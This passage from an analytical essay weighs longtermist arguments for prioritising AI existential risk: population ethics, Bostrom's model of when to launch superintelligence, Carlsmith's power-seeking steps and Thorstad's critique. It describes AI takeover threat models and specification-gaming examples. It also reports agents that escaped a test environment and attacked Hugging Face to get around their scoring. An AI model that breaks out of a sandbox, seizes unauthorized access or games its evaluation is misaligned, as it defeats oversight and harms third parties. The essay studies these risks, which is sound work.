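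### Diminishing value

Another way to lower the estimated value of the future is to hold that extra lives add less and less value. The first ten billion good lives may matter enormously and the next ten billion rather less, with the total approaching a ceiling. Many people's intuitions support this view. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, free and wonderfully happy, on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. According to the paper, it is common sense that we should not trade a guarantee of this world for a 0.1 per cent chance of a better one and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction, however good the better world was.

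Beckstead replies with a story in which world leaders decide, mainly for the sake of future generations, to build a system that can deflect asteroids. Scientists then discover that people from an unreachable region of space planted life on Earth, and that vast numbers of them lived wonderful lives long ago. If extra lives have diminishing value across the whole of history, this discovery makes the future worth less, and the leaders should care less about deflecting asteroids, which seems absurd. A defender of this view could count only the lives that come after the decision, but would then need to explain why the count starts there.

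In 1984, Parfit had found a further problem with putting a ceiling on the value of happiness. Hardly anyone would put a ceiling on how bad suffering can be, since more suffering always makes things worse. But if only happiness has a ceiling, a large enough future is bad even when one person in billions suffers and everyone else lives well. Parfit therefore thought we must remove the ceiling on happiness. He admitted that the alternatives he considered were also implausible, and he did not find a theory that avoided all the difficulties.

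A low ceiling reduces the value of the far future relative to the present, which makes Bostrom's argument from size much weaker. It also means that almost any civilisation that lasts will end up close to the ceiling, so V(OK) is nearly fixed. This gives anyone who still cares most about the long term a better reason to follow maxipok.

### Doubts about space

If nobody ever settles another star system, Beckstead's minimum falls to a 1 per cent chance of a billion years on Earth, or 10 million expected years. On these figures, his most cautious, the comparison reverses, because lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million adds only 10 expected years, a tenth of what we would gain by making the present century go twice as well.

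The argument can work without space settlement. If humanity has an even chance of lasting a billion years on Earth, the same one-in-a-million reduction adds 500 expected years, which is five times the benefit of doubling the value of this century. But the enormous margins in this literature depend on settling other star systems. Beckstead argues that settlement appears technologically possible, that our descendants would have up to a billion years to develop the means, and that confidence that they never will is hard to justify. A civilisation spread across many planets would also be safer, since a disaster on one would spare the others. These points support his modest 1 per cent, but they do little to show that 10²³ people, let alone 10³⁸, will ever live around the stars of the supercluster.

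### Whether the future is good on balance

Every calculation so far has assumed that an average future life, or an average future century, is good. Suppose a surviving humanity has a chance g of a good future worth G and a chance b of a bad one that does harm B. Counting only its effect on the future, preventing extinction is then worthwhile if g × G is greater than b × B. If, for illustration, g is 0.9 and b is 0.1, survival makes things worse in expectation when B is more than nine times G. A larger future makes this worry more serious, because a civilisation that spreads across the stars could spread suffering with it.

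Beckstead was inclined to think that future periods would be much better than ours on average, provided our descendants built a vast civilisation and kept a decent portion of the good in our values. For his lower estimates, he assumed only that future periods would be about as good as the present. Even this assumption is less cautious than it looks, because someone who counts the suffering of animals on factory farms may doubt that the present is good on balance. Parfit expressed a hope more than a forecast when he wrote, in a later book that Beckstead quotes, that our descendants "might, I believe, make the further future very good".

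Another reply is that extinction is permanent, whereas if humanity survives, later generations will know more about what makes life good and can still change course. This is a good reason for caution when the evidence is unclear, but it assumes that later generations will have both the power and the will to act on that knowledge. They would not have both under a permanent dictatorship or an AI with indifferent or cruel goals.

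Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe partly answers the objection, because it includes futures that go irreparably wrong. A follower of maxipok would therefore not count it as a success to prevent extinction in a way that led to lasting tyranny. Someone who expects most long futures to be bad would still have little reason, on grounds of the far future alone, to prevent human extinction. But they would have a strong reason to make the worst futures less likely, and Beckstead's wider thesis also covers that work.

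## Whether it is good that future people exist

The huge numbers in the argument from size matter only if it is good to bring people into existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives two examples of questions in population ethics: whether creating additional happy creatures can make the world better, and whether anyone has a moral obligation to have children.

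### The total view and person-affecting views

On the total view, each life has a level of well-being, w, and the value of an outcome is the sum of these levels for everyone who ever lives:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Creating someone whose life will be at 50 therefore adds as much value as raising an existing person's life from 20 to 70.

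People who hold a person-affecting view think an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway, so creating a happy new person is not an improvement. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

The narrowest version of the person-affecting view counts only people alive now. A broader version also counts people not yet born, provided they will exist whichever option we choose. Over long periods the two versions differ little, because any large change in society alters who meets whom and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed under both options.

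### Hard cases

Almost everyone thinks a couple has a strong reason not to conceive a child they know will have a short life of constant pain, but few people think a couple does wrong by deciding not to have a happy child. Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry. Narveson's slogan fits the case of the happy child, since nobody misses out if that child never exists. But the same reasoning makes it hard to explain why the first couple should not conceive for the child's sake, since nobody is spared pain if the child never exists.

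A person-affecting theorist can add a rule that new miserable lives make an outcome worse but new happy lives never make it better. Under this rule, human extinction would be an improvement as far as future people are concerned, because even an excellent future would contain some miserable people, and no number of happy ones could make up for them.

Parfit illustrates his non-identity problem with a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child now. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start in life, although its life is still worth living. If she had waited, she would have had a different child and given that one a better start. Her decision seems to be a mistake, but it is worse for no one, because the child she has would otherwise not exist. Large policies raise the same problem, since different AI policies over a century would lead to different people being born.

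The total view handles both examples easily, but it has trouble with the Repugnant Conclusion. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius 2013) illustrates the problem with two populations, A and Z. Suppose A has ten billion people at welfare level 100, for a total of one trillion. Z has two trillion people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, for a total of two trillion. On the total view, Z is better. Parfit's general point was that, on this view, for any population of at least ten billion very happy people, some larger population like Z would be better.

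One way to avoid this is to set a critical level above zero and subtract it from each person's well-being. If the level is 5, each person in Z contributes 1 − 5 = −4, and Z is far worse than A. But then creating someone who would be mildly glad to be alive makes the world worse, and creating enough such people would be worse than creating a few who suffer terribly.

The Repugnant Conclusion is a serious objection to the total view but a much weaker one to the third premise. Someone who prefers A to Z can still think A is better than an empty planet. They only have to reject the idea that value always rises in proportion to the number of people.

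The choice of view changes how bad the possible results of advanced AI would be. In the table, a bad future is one in which lives are, on average, worse than no life at all.

| View | Extinction | A much smaller population, equally well off | A long but bad future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Loses all the value of a good future | Loses value in proportion to the missing people | Worse than extinction |
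| Only people alive now count | Cuts short the lives of people alive now | No loss, if the cause is fewer births | Bad only while people alive now are living in it |
| New miserable lives count, new happy ones do not | Cuts short present lives but prevents later misery | No loss, and perhaps a gain | Worse than extinction |

Anyone who counts only people alive now must also reject Parfit's ranking of the two nuclear wars. On their view, killing the last 1 per cent of humanity adds only about a hundredth to the harm of killing the first 99 per cent.

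### Bostrom's two answers in 2003

Bostrom (2003), who counted the lives lost to delay, also considered a utilitarian whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. On this view, extinction is bad because it makes past or present lives worse, not because possible lives are lost.

Bostrom first assumed that nobody now alive would live long enough to benefit from settling space. Sudden extinction would then take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion people, or 240 billion years of life. He thought this loss was comparable to continuing tragedies such as poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that reducing existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". On this assumption, where someone should direct their efforts would depend on where they were best placed to help.

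Bostrom then allowed that advanced AI or a cure for ageing might arrive within the lifetime of people already alive. Because forecasts of technology are so unreliable, he thought it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of a billion years of experience would give someone now living ten million expected years, against the 40 they could otherwise expect. He was less sure that extra resources would do people this much good, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he saw no clear reason why these must soon stop adding to well-being.

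A total utilitarian can simply put safety first, but for a person-affecting utilitarian speed matters too, because the people alive today have to live long enough to see humanity settle space. This means weighing the risk that they die of old age before the technology arrives against the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone.

### The best time to launch superintelligence

Twenty-three years later, Bostrom (2026) modelled that trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that considers only the interests of existing people. It leaves out, among other things, digital minds and the chance that we live in a simulation. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

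His simplest model has two options, launching at once or never. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

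(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and so whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the limit falls to 33 per cent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives.

The 97 per cent figure applies only if the alternative is never to launch. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting may be better than either. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's solution for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

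(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives about 19 per cent. Once the risk has fallen below that level, waiting another year would lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths than it would gain through greater safety. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the risk people finally accept.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
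|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | About 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | About 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The waiting times come from Bostrom, and the second column is calculated from the formula. When progress is very slow, the best policy in the model is to launch immediately, even with a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, because waiting would achieve so little before most people now alive died.

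A total utilitarian would use the same technical forecast very differently. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the future lasts a billion years if humanity survives, each year of it is worth the same, and waiting brings no other danger. The best wait is then about 170 years, when the risk is around one in a hundred million. Counting only existing people shortens the wait to 9.4 years.

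Bostrom then relaxes the assumptions. Discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if he also allows for most people's unwillingness to take an even chance of doubling their remaining years or dying at once.

In another model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists and researchers can test the actual system. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best policy is to pause for 3.6 months between building AGI and deploying it. If people could also bring AGI forward, they should build it at once and pause for 1.3 years, and so deploy it 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. Bostrom summarises this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The result depends on a burst of safety progress after AGI is built,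 which he assumes and cannot yet measure.

He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worse off shortens the ideal delay. Someone who thinks that life beyond about seventy adds little would wait longer. An anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence would also justify a longer delay, since more people could survive it.

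One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the harm of waiting. He turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day among eight billion people is less than 0.8 per cent a year. The rates differ because most deaths come late in life. If the death rate stayed at its current level and safety improved by 10 per cent a year, it would be best to launch once the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent, instead of 19. But the rate will rise as the people alive today age, so the right figure is probably between the two. His general conclusion that a person-affecting view favours fairly short waits may still hold, but his specific dates are less reliable.

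### Replies to the timing paper

The strongest objections concerned what existing people want. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that years of healthy life are a poor measure of what people want, because they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people care about their parents as well as their children, which favours an earlier launch. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

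Another commenter observed that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have risked humanity's survival for any faint hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments already favour living citizens over people who might exist in the future, and spend far less on nuclear waste or climate change than on present comforts. This shows that people care less about the future but, as the commenter pointed out, not that they are indifferent to extinction. A model that counts only existing people's years of life needs the stronger claim.

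Other readers thought the model left out important outcomes. An AI that stayed under the control of a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. If such futures are likely, the surgery analogy is too favourable, because the worst result of an operation is usually death.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objected that Bostrom did not mention consent. Häggström thought nobody should take a step this momentous unless a solid majority of the world's population agreed. He also doubted that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He was guessing, without survey data, but he was right that the model assumes an answer to whether people would accept such a trade.

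Bostrom wrote that his analysis did not by itself support any policy, and he listed ways in which a pause could backfire, from secret development to a permanent ban. Kulveit predicted that people would cite the paper to argue for acceleration anyway, and some early coverage nearly did so. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The Brazilian magazine article *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (Exame, 2026) reported that, by the paper's logic, building superintelligence would be justified even if it destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100. The article presented as a general verdict a limit that applies to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it.

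In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder found that developers who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques might therefore lead such developers to deploy AGI sooner, so spreading the techniques would not always reduce existential risk.

Bostrom replied to his critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct or that he endorsed it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more complex ethical view, or a caucus in an imaginary "moral parliament". In such a parliament, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

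### How longtermists answer

Some longtermists argue that neutrality about new happy lives is incoherent. If creating Ann at a welfare level of 50 is as good as not creating her, and so is creating her at 80, then the two lives must be equally good, although 80 is plainly better for Ann. A defender can reply that the options cannot be ranked, so creating her is neither better nor worse than not creating her, nor equally good. This avoids the contradiction but leaves many choices about the future unresolved. *Common sense cases where hypothetical future people matter*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeals to everyday examples instead. A commenter replied that every ethical position has to start from some fundamental assumptions, and that for some people the person-affecting intuition is strong enough to be one of them.

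Donors facing moral uncertainty can weight each view by how likely they think it is to be true, without settling the disagreement. Suppose a donor can either save 100,000 living people for certain or lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk saves 8,000 of them in expectation, so a person-affecting donor should save the 100,000. But on 80,000 Hours' estimate of forty quadrillion future people, lowering the risk also secures forty billion future lives in expectation. A donor who gives the total view only a 1 per cent chance of being true might still count these as 400 million lives, 4,000 times as many as the 100,000.

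This calculation needs a common scale for comparing value across moral theories, and nobody has found one that everyone accepts. It also gives the most influence to whichever theory assigns the largest values, however improbable that theory is. By the same reasoning, a 1 per cent chance that only misery counts could make a vast future look terrible. In a moral parliament, the total view could not win just because it assigns large values, and its delegates would have to share influence with those who speak for existing people. The parliament would probably support a substantial effort to prevent extinction alongside other work, which is much less than strong longtermists want.

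Longtermists can also grant that extinction is not so bad and focus instead on the quality of the future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper argues that strong longtermism survives on person-affecting views because preventing extinction is not the only way to affect the far future. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, explains that Greaves and MacAskill hold that we might improve expected well-being given that a large future population exists. For AI, this would mean preventing a lasting tyranny or a system that treats people badly.

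The non-identity problem makes the answer weakest here. A century of tyranny and a century of freedom would produce almost entirely different people. If the people under the tyranny still had lives worth living, the tyranny would be worse for hardly any of them, since they would not have existed in freedom. Longtermists can reply that how well off people are matters, whoever they turn out to be. Most of us would agree, and would say the same of the fourteen-year-old's child. But a strict person-affecting theorist can reject this reply and accept that neither the girl nor the tyrant has made things worse for the people they brought into existence. On this view, the far future gives a reason to prevent only those regimes under which life would be worse than never existing.

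## Why AI was ranked above other risks

Someone who accepts the argument from the size of the future has a reason to prevent any catastrophe that would end or ruin it, but no particular reason to work on AI, which Bostrom had ranked only fourth in 2002. To choose between problems, effective altruists usually apply three tests. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, neglectedness is how little money and work it already attracts, and tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve. The best opportunities tend to go first, so later money does less. If returns fall in proportion to what people already spend, the value of one more dollar is roughly

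scale × tractability ÷ current spending

A smaller problem can therefore be the better use of a dollar if hardly anyone is working on it.

### Scale

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quickly dismissed natural disasters as an extinction risk. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's law of succession estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n trials as 1 ÷ (n + 2), which gives 1 ÷ 102, or just under 1 per cent, for the next century. Critch and Krueger called this estimate naive and treated it as a maximum. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced AI are too new to have such a reassuring record.

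In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Relative to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | One third |
| Nuclear war | About 1 in 1,000 | One hundredth |
| Climate change | About 1 in 1,000 | One hundredth |
| Natural pandemics | About 1 in 10,000 | One thousandth |

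He put the total from all sources at about one in six. These were personal judgments, and he warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size could erase AI's lead over engineered pandemics, but not its lead over nuclear war or climate change. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many AI researchers signed in 2023, places extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but does not rank them.

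Ord's table leaves out any disaster from which humanity would recover, even a nuclear war that killed billions.

### The conversation of January 2014

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the distinction between global catastrophic and existential risk hardly mattered. He defended this view against Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, in a conversation on 16 January 2014 that was published as a transcript (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014).

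Karnofsky drew a curve of living standards and human control over the environment that stayed flat for most of history and then rose steeply. He granted for the sake of argument that the far future was worth an enormous number of lives, and that humanity had to continue this rise to reach it. But nobody fully understood why the rise had begun, and it might depend on norms of cooperation or a scientific culture that a disaster could destroy. Any unprecedented global damage might end the rise for good, so he thought it "kind of nonsense" to sort disasters by whether they could kill everyone.

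Yudkowsky equated existential risk with "anything that stops you from colonizing the galaxy". Karnofsky drew one pie chart for bioterrorism and another for climate change, each with a large area for global catastrophe and a thin slice for existential risk. Yudkowsky accepted both charts but cared only about the existential risk. He said warming would cause extinction only if something exotic followed, such as a war fought with biological weapons or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. Muehlhauser complained that GiveWell was investigating catastrophes that "knowably don't matter", given where most of the value lies.

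AI's ranking depends heavily on which catastrophes would be permanent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that climate change and AI each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe this century. Someone who counts all such catastrophes equally has no reason to rank AI higher. But if an AI catastrophe would always be permanent, and only one climate catastrophe in a hundred would be, the existential risk is 10 per cent from AI and 0.1 per cent from climate change, the same ratio as in Ord's table. If civilisation is so fragile that half of all climate catastrophes would be permanent, the existential risk from AI is only twice that from climate change. Longtermists therefore rank AI higher partly because they expect humanity to recover from almost any other catastrophe.

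Karnofsky accepted this kind of arithmetic but doubted that anyone knew the fractions well enough to use it. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed because of a different assumption. He expected that both reaching the stars and the main threats to doing so would depend on something unlike the present world, such as an AI that improves itself. Karnofsky thought AGI would probably be one of several jumps along the way. He compared economic and social progress to a giant wave that people should push, and said his visitors feared the wave because of one fish in it.

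Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed more than they had expected. Karnofsky complained that people kept telling him to read Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which puts existential risk first regardless of whether it is neglected. Yudkowsky replied that this "can't possibly be right" as a way to choose where to give. He later reread the paper and found nothing false in it, but wished it had included a caveat that charities devoted to existential risk might not be the best way to reduce it. He also rejected the argument that AI deserves money if there is "even a chance" of disaster. He put the danger from AI above 50 per cent, whereas Karnofsky thought AGI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. When Yudkowsky asked whether their different views of AI could explain the whole disagreement, Karnofsky said that was possible.

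That afternoon, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about value. Karnofsky compared the world to a painting with dirt on it. He was sure he wanted to clean off the dirt, which stood for present suffering, but much less sure that doubling the size of the canvas would double the painting's worth. He gave rival worldviews roughly equal weight rather than favouring the one that put the largest number on what was at stake. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could see a galactic civilisation would recognise its enormous value. Karnofsky expected to find the flaw in that argument within ten years, and they ended the discussion there.

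But he had already said that existential risk received far too little funding, and Muehlhauser and colleagues report that he expected to put substantial resources into speculative work on the far future. Open Philanthropy, where he later directed grants, made AI a focus area in 2016. He did not need to fully accept the argument from size, because a higher estimate of the danger from AI could persuade him on its own.

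### What researchers estimate

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The newest answers date from December 2024 and were published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

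These figures show that the concern extends well beyond longtermists, but they are weak evidence for the probability itself. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied. Respondents' forecasts also changed greatly with the wording. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that estimates in one of these surveys ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The survey question concerns only AI, so the answers cannot show that AI is more dangerous than a pandemic.

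Several researchers gave higher figures in September 2026, after a colleague resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). People who choose safety work or speak out about it are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. In a poll of 50 Nordic researchers reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, while others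 called the evidence very weak or declined to estimate.

The definition of catastrophe matters here as much as it did in 2014. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 specialists in AI risk judged 18 of 24 kinds of harm more than 10 per cent likely to be catastrophic by 2030. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to qualify, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. IDM also reports that an earlier forecasting tournament put the chance of human *extinction* from AI this century near 3 per cent, which is about the same as Ord's figure for engineered pandemics and thirty times his figure for nuclear war or climate change.

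### From capable systems to catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has broken the case for a high probability into steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists them as six claims about the years to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
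4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

For power-seeking to end in a total loss of human power, people must also fail to correct the systems or shut them down in time. (Some who accept every other step deny the last one, because they would welcome AI successors.)

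The probability that all six claims are true is the product of each claim's probability given the ones before it. That product is about 26 per cent if each probability is 80 per cent, and less than 5 per cent if each is 60 per cent. Modest disagreements about each claim can therefore produce very different results, which may be one reason experts' estimates vary so much.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has long criticised such estimates, attacks the claim about power-seeking. Its usual support is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to acquire the same means. An AI that makes paperclips can use more energy and computers, and so can one that looks for a cure for cancer. Thorstad separates three claims that often run together:

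- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently.

Carlsmith's conclusion depends on AI agents going as far as permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments for expecting this fail. Very few people want to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

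One of these arguments is that training often instils the wrong goal. A program lost points for any unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple and that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that slightly overvalues green tea, for example, is misaligned but harmless. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

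Another argument is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain sense, most ways of assigning value to outcomes favour keeping options open. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut itself down or enter a room where it can choose between two other outcomes. If no two outcomes are equally valuable, the three can be ranked in six orders. Shutdown comes first in only two of these, so most orders favour staying switched on.

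Thorstad answers with an example he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with many harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. The same method of counting outcomes now implies that most agents would choose to count sheep forever. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would treat all these states as much the same, but would then be conceding that the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad adds that training does not pick values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but a decent person who helps her has not just been lucky in their values.

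He also concludes that if the main arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, the case for longtermism may be weaker too, because many longtermists name AI as the largest existential risk of the century. Work on poverty, global health or climate change would then become relatively more attractive. He is right, but the size of the effect depends on how far the risk estimate falls. If Ord's estimate for AI fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, AI would rank below engineered pandemics but still be ten times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. A longtermist might then switch causes without giving up longtermism.

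### How strong the objection is

Thorstad has found gaps in the arguments for catastrophic power-seeking, but has not shown that it will not happen. People have to decide whether to prepare before there is proof either way. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) conceded that advanced AI might not act as an agent, and that a superior intelligence with a bad goal might not dominate the world. It concluded that deep uncertainty is a reason to prepare when a danger is plausible and the stakes are extremely large.

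That reply can also be used to justify concern about implausible dangers. In 2014 Karnofsky objected to people who had no idea whether something would happen and therefore gave it at least a one-in-a-thousand chance, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was a mistake. There must be some positive reason to think the danger plausible. GiveWell argued by analogy that, since a fairly small gain in intelligence over their ancestors seems to have given humans control over the fate of other species, machines that surpassed us might come to control ours. The analogy supports the view that superior intelligence brings power, but it gives little evidence about what goals an AI would have.

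More direct evidence on that question came in July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper, when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a security test and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to get around it. They sought unauthorized access as a means to a test result, as instrumental convergence predicts. The incident also weakens Thorstad's appeal to GPT-4o, because a model that gives good answers to moral questions may still behave badly when it has a task to finish. But nothing in the account suggests that the agents sought lasting control over people, so the incident does not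 fill the largest gap that Thorstad identified.

Carlsmith's argument also assumes less than Thorstad's strongest claim, which concerns a wide range of intelligent agents. It requires only that some of the systems people deploy seek power on a large scale. A world with millions of agents might contain a few very dangerous ones even if most were harmless, though the harmless ones could help stop them.

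Other routes to disaster don't require an AI that seeks power. Critch and Krueger include the economic displacement of humans and "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that could lead to catastrophe. Krueger told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that people hand over more and more power to AI as it automates more of the economy. Governments could also use AI as a weapon or to control their own populations. Thorstad's objection doesn't apply to these dangers, but they need separate arguments, and some might be easier to reverse than a hostile takeover.

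### Neglectedness, then and now

In 2015 AI easily met the criterion of neglectedness. GiveWell found that MIRI and Bostrom's institute in Oxford each had about $1 million a year, and that Elon Musk had just promised $10 million for research grants. Climate change already received much more attention, and Karnofsky had said in 2014 that this would keep it off GiveWell's list if he trusted the mainstream forecasts. He was interested in geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, because the forecasts might be wrong and the worst cases much worse than predicted.

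Even Yudkowsky thought that AI research would run short of good uses for money fairly soon, at perhaps $10 million a year. Muehlhauser and colleagues record him saying that he would next fund a group that taught people to reason better. He said he would then fund defences against engineered viruses and bacteria, perhaps even before that group ran out of good uses for money.

By that standard, AI safety is no longer neglected. Thorstad mentions that a single organisation, the Future of Life Institute, received more than $600 million. Britain and the United States have set up government institutes, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ safety researchers. If annual spending had risen from $2 million to $200 million, for example, then by the formula at the start of this section an extra dollar would now do a hundredth as much good as it did then, unless the danger had grown or the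 problem had become easier to work on.

The same formula gives a rough way to compare AI with other causes. If tractability is equal, AI ranks above engineered pandemics on Ord's estimates only as long as AI safety receives less than three times as much money. That comparison is close enough to depend on which budgets one counts, since health agencies spend a great deal on ordinary outbreaks and much less on a virus designed to kill everyone. For climate change the limit is a hundred times as much money, and AI still ranks higher today because the world spends far more on climate change than on AI safety.

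Total spending also doesn't show what the money is spent on. A company has good commercial reasons to make its models obey customers, and weaker ones to pay for research that might show it should not release its next model. Outside scrutiny may therefore remain neglected even as the field's total funding grows. Some insiders seem to think so. In interviews that SMARTmania describes, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, and Jeffrey Ladish said he had left Anthropic because AI development needs real government oversight. GiveWell had noticed another gap in 2015, when its adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that AI's potential to upset relations between nuclear powers might be one of the most serious and least studied risks, though also one of the hardest to address.

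### Tractability

Tractability was the weakest part of the case. GiveWell had no evidence that safety research would lower the risk of catastrophe, but it and its advisers found this intuitively plausible. They listed problems that researchers could start on, such as teaching systems to learn human values and making their decisions easier to understand. There were also people willing to do the work. The Future of Life Institute received more than 300 applications for Musk's money, requesting nearly $100 million in total. Five years later, Critch and Krueger described 29 research directions. They did not guarantee that any would help, and they discussed the possible harmful side effects of each.

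Yudkowsky thought little could be done about nuclear weapons beyond deterrence, and Muehlhauser thought it was easier to make a synthetic virus than to stop it from spreading. Karnofsky had more faith in general progress because he thought a richer, more peaceful world would handle every kind of emergency better. Muehlhauser doubted that such progress would help with AI. He argued that many teams can work on AGI at once, while work on Friendly AI has to be done in sequence, so economic growth might speed up AGI more than Friendly AI.

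GiveWell also worried that early research would be wasted if the danger was decades away, because people who understood it better might do all the important work later. This objection has weakened as researchers have come to expect advanced AI sooner, although a shorter wait also leaves less time for slow research to produce results. Nobody has yet measured how much any of this work lowers the probability of catastrophe.

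## What would be lost if AI replaced humanity

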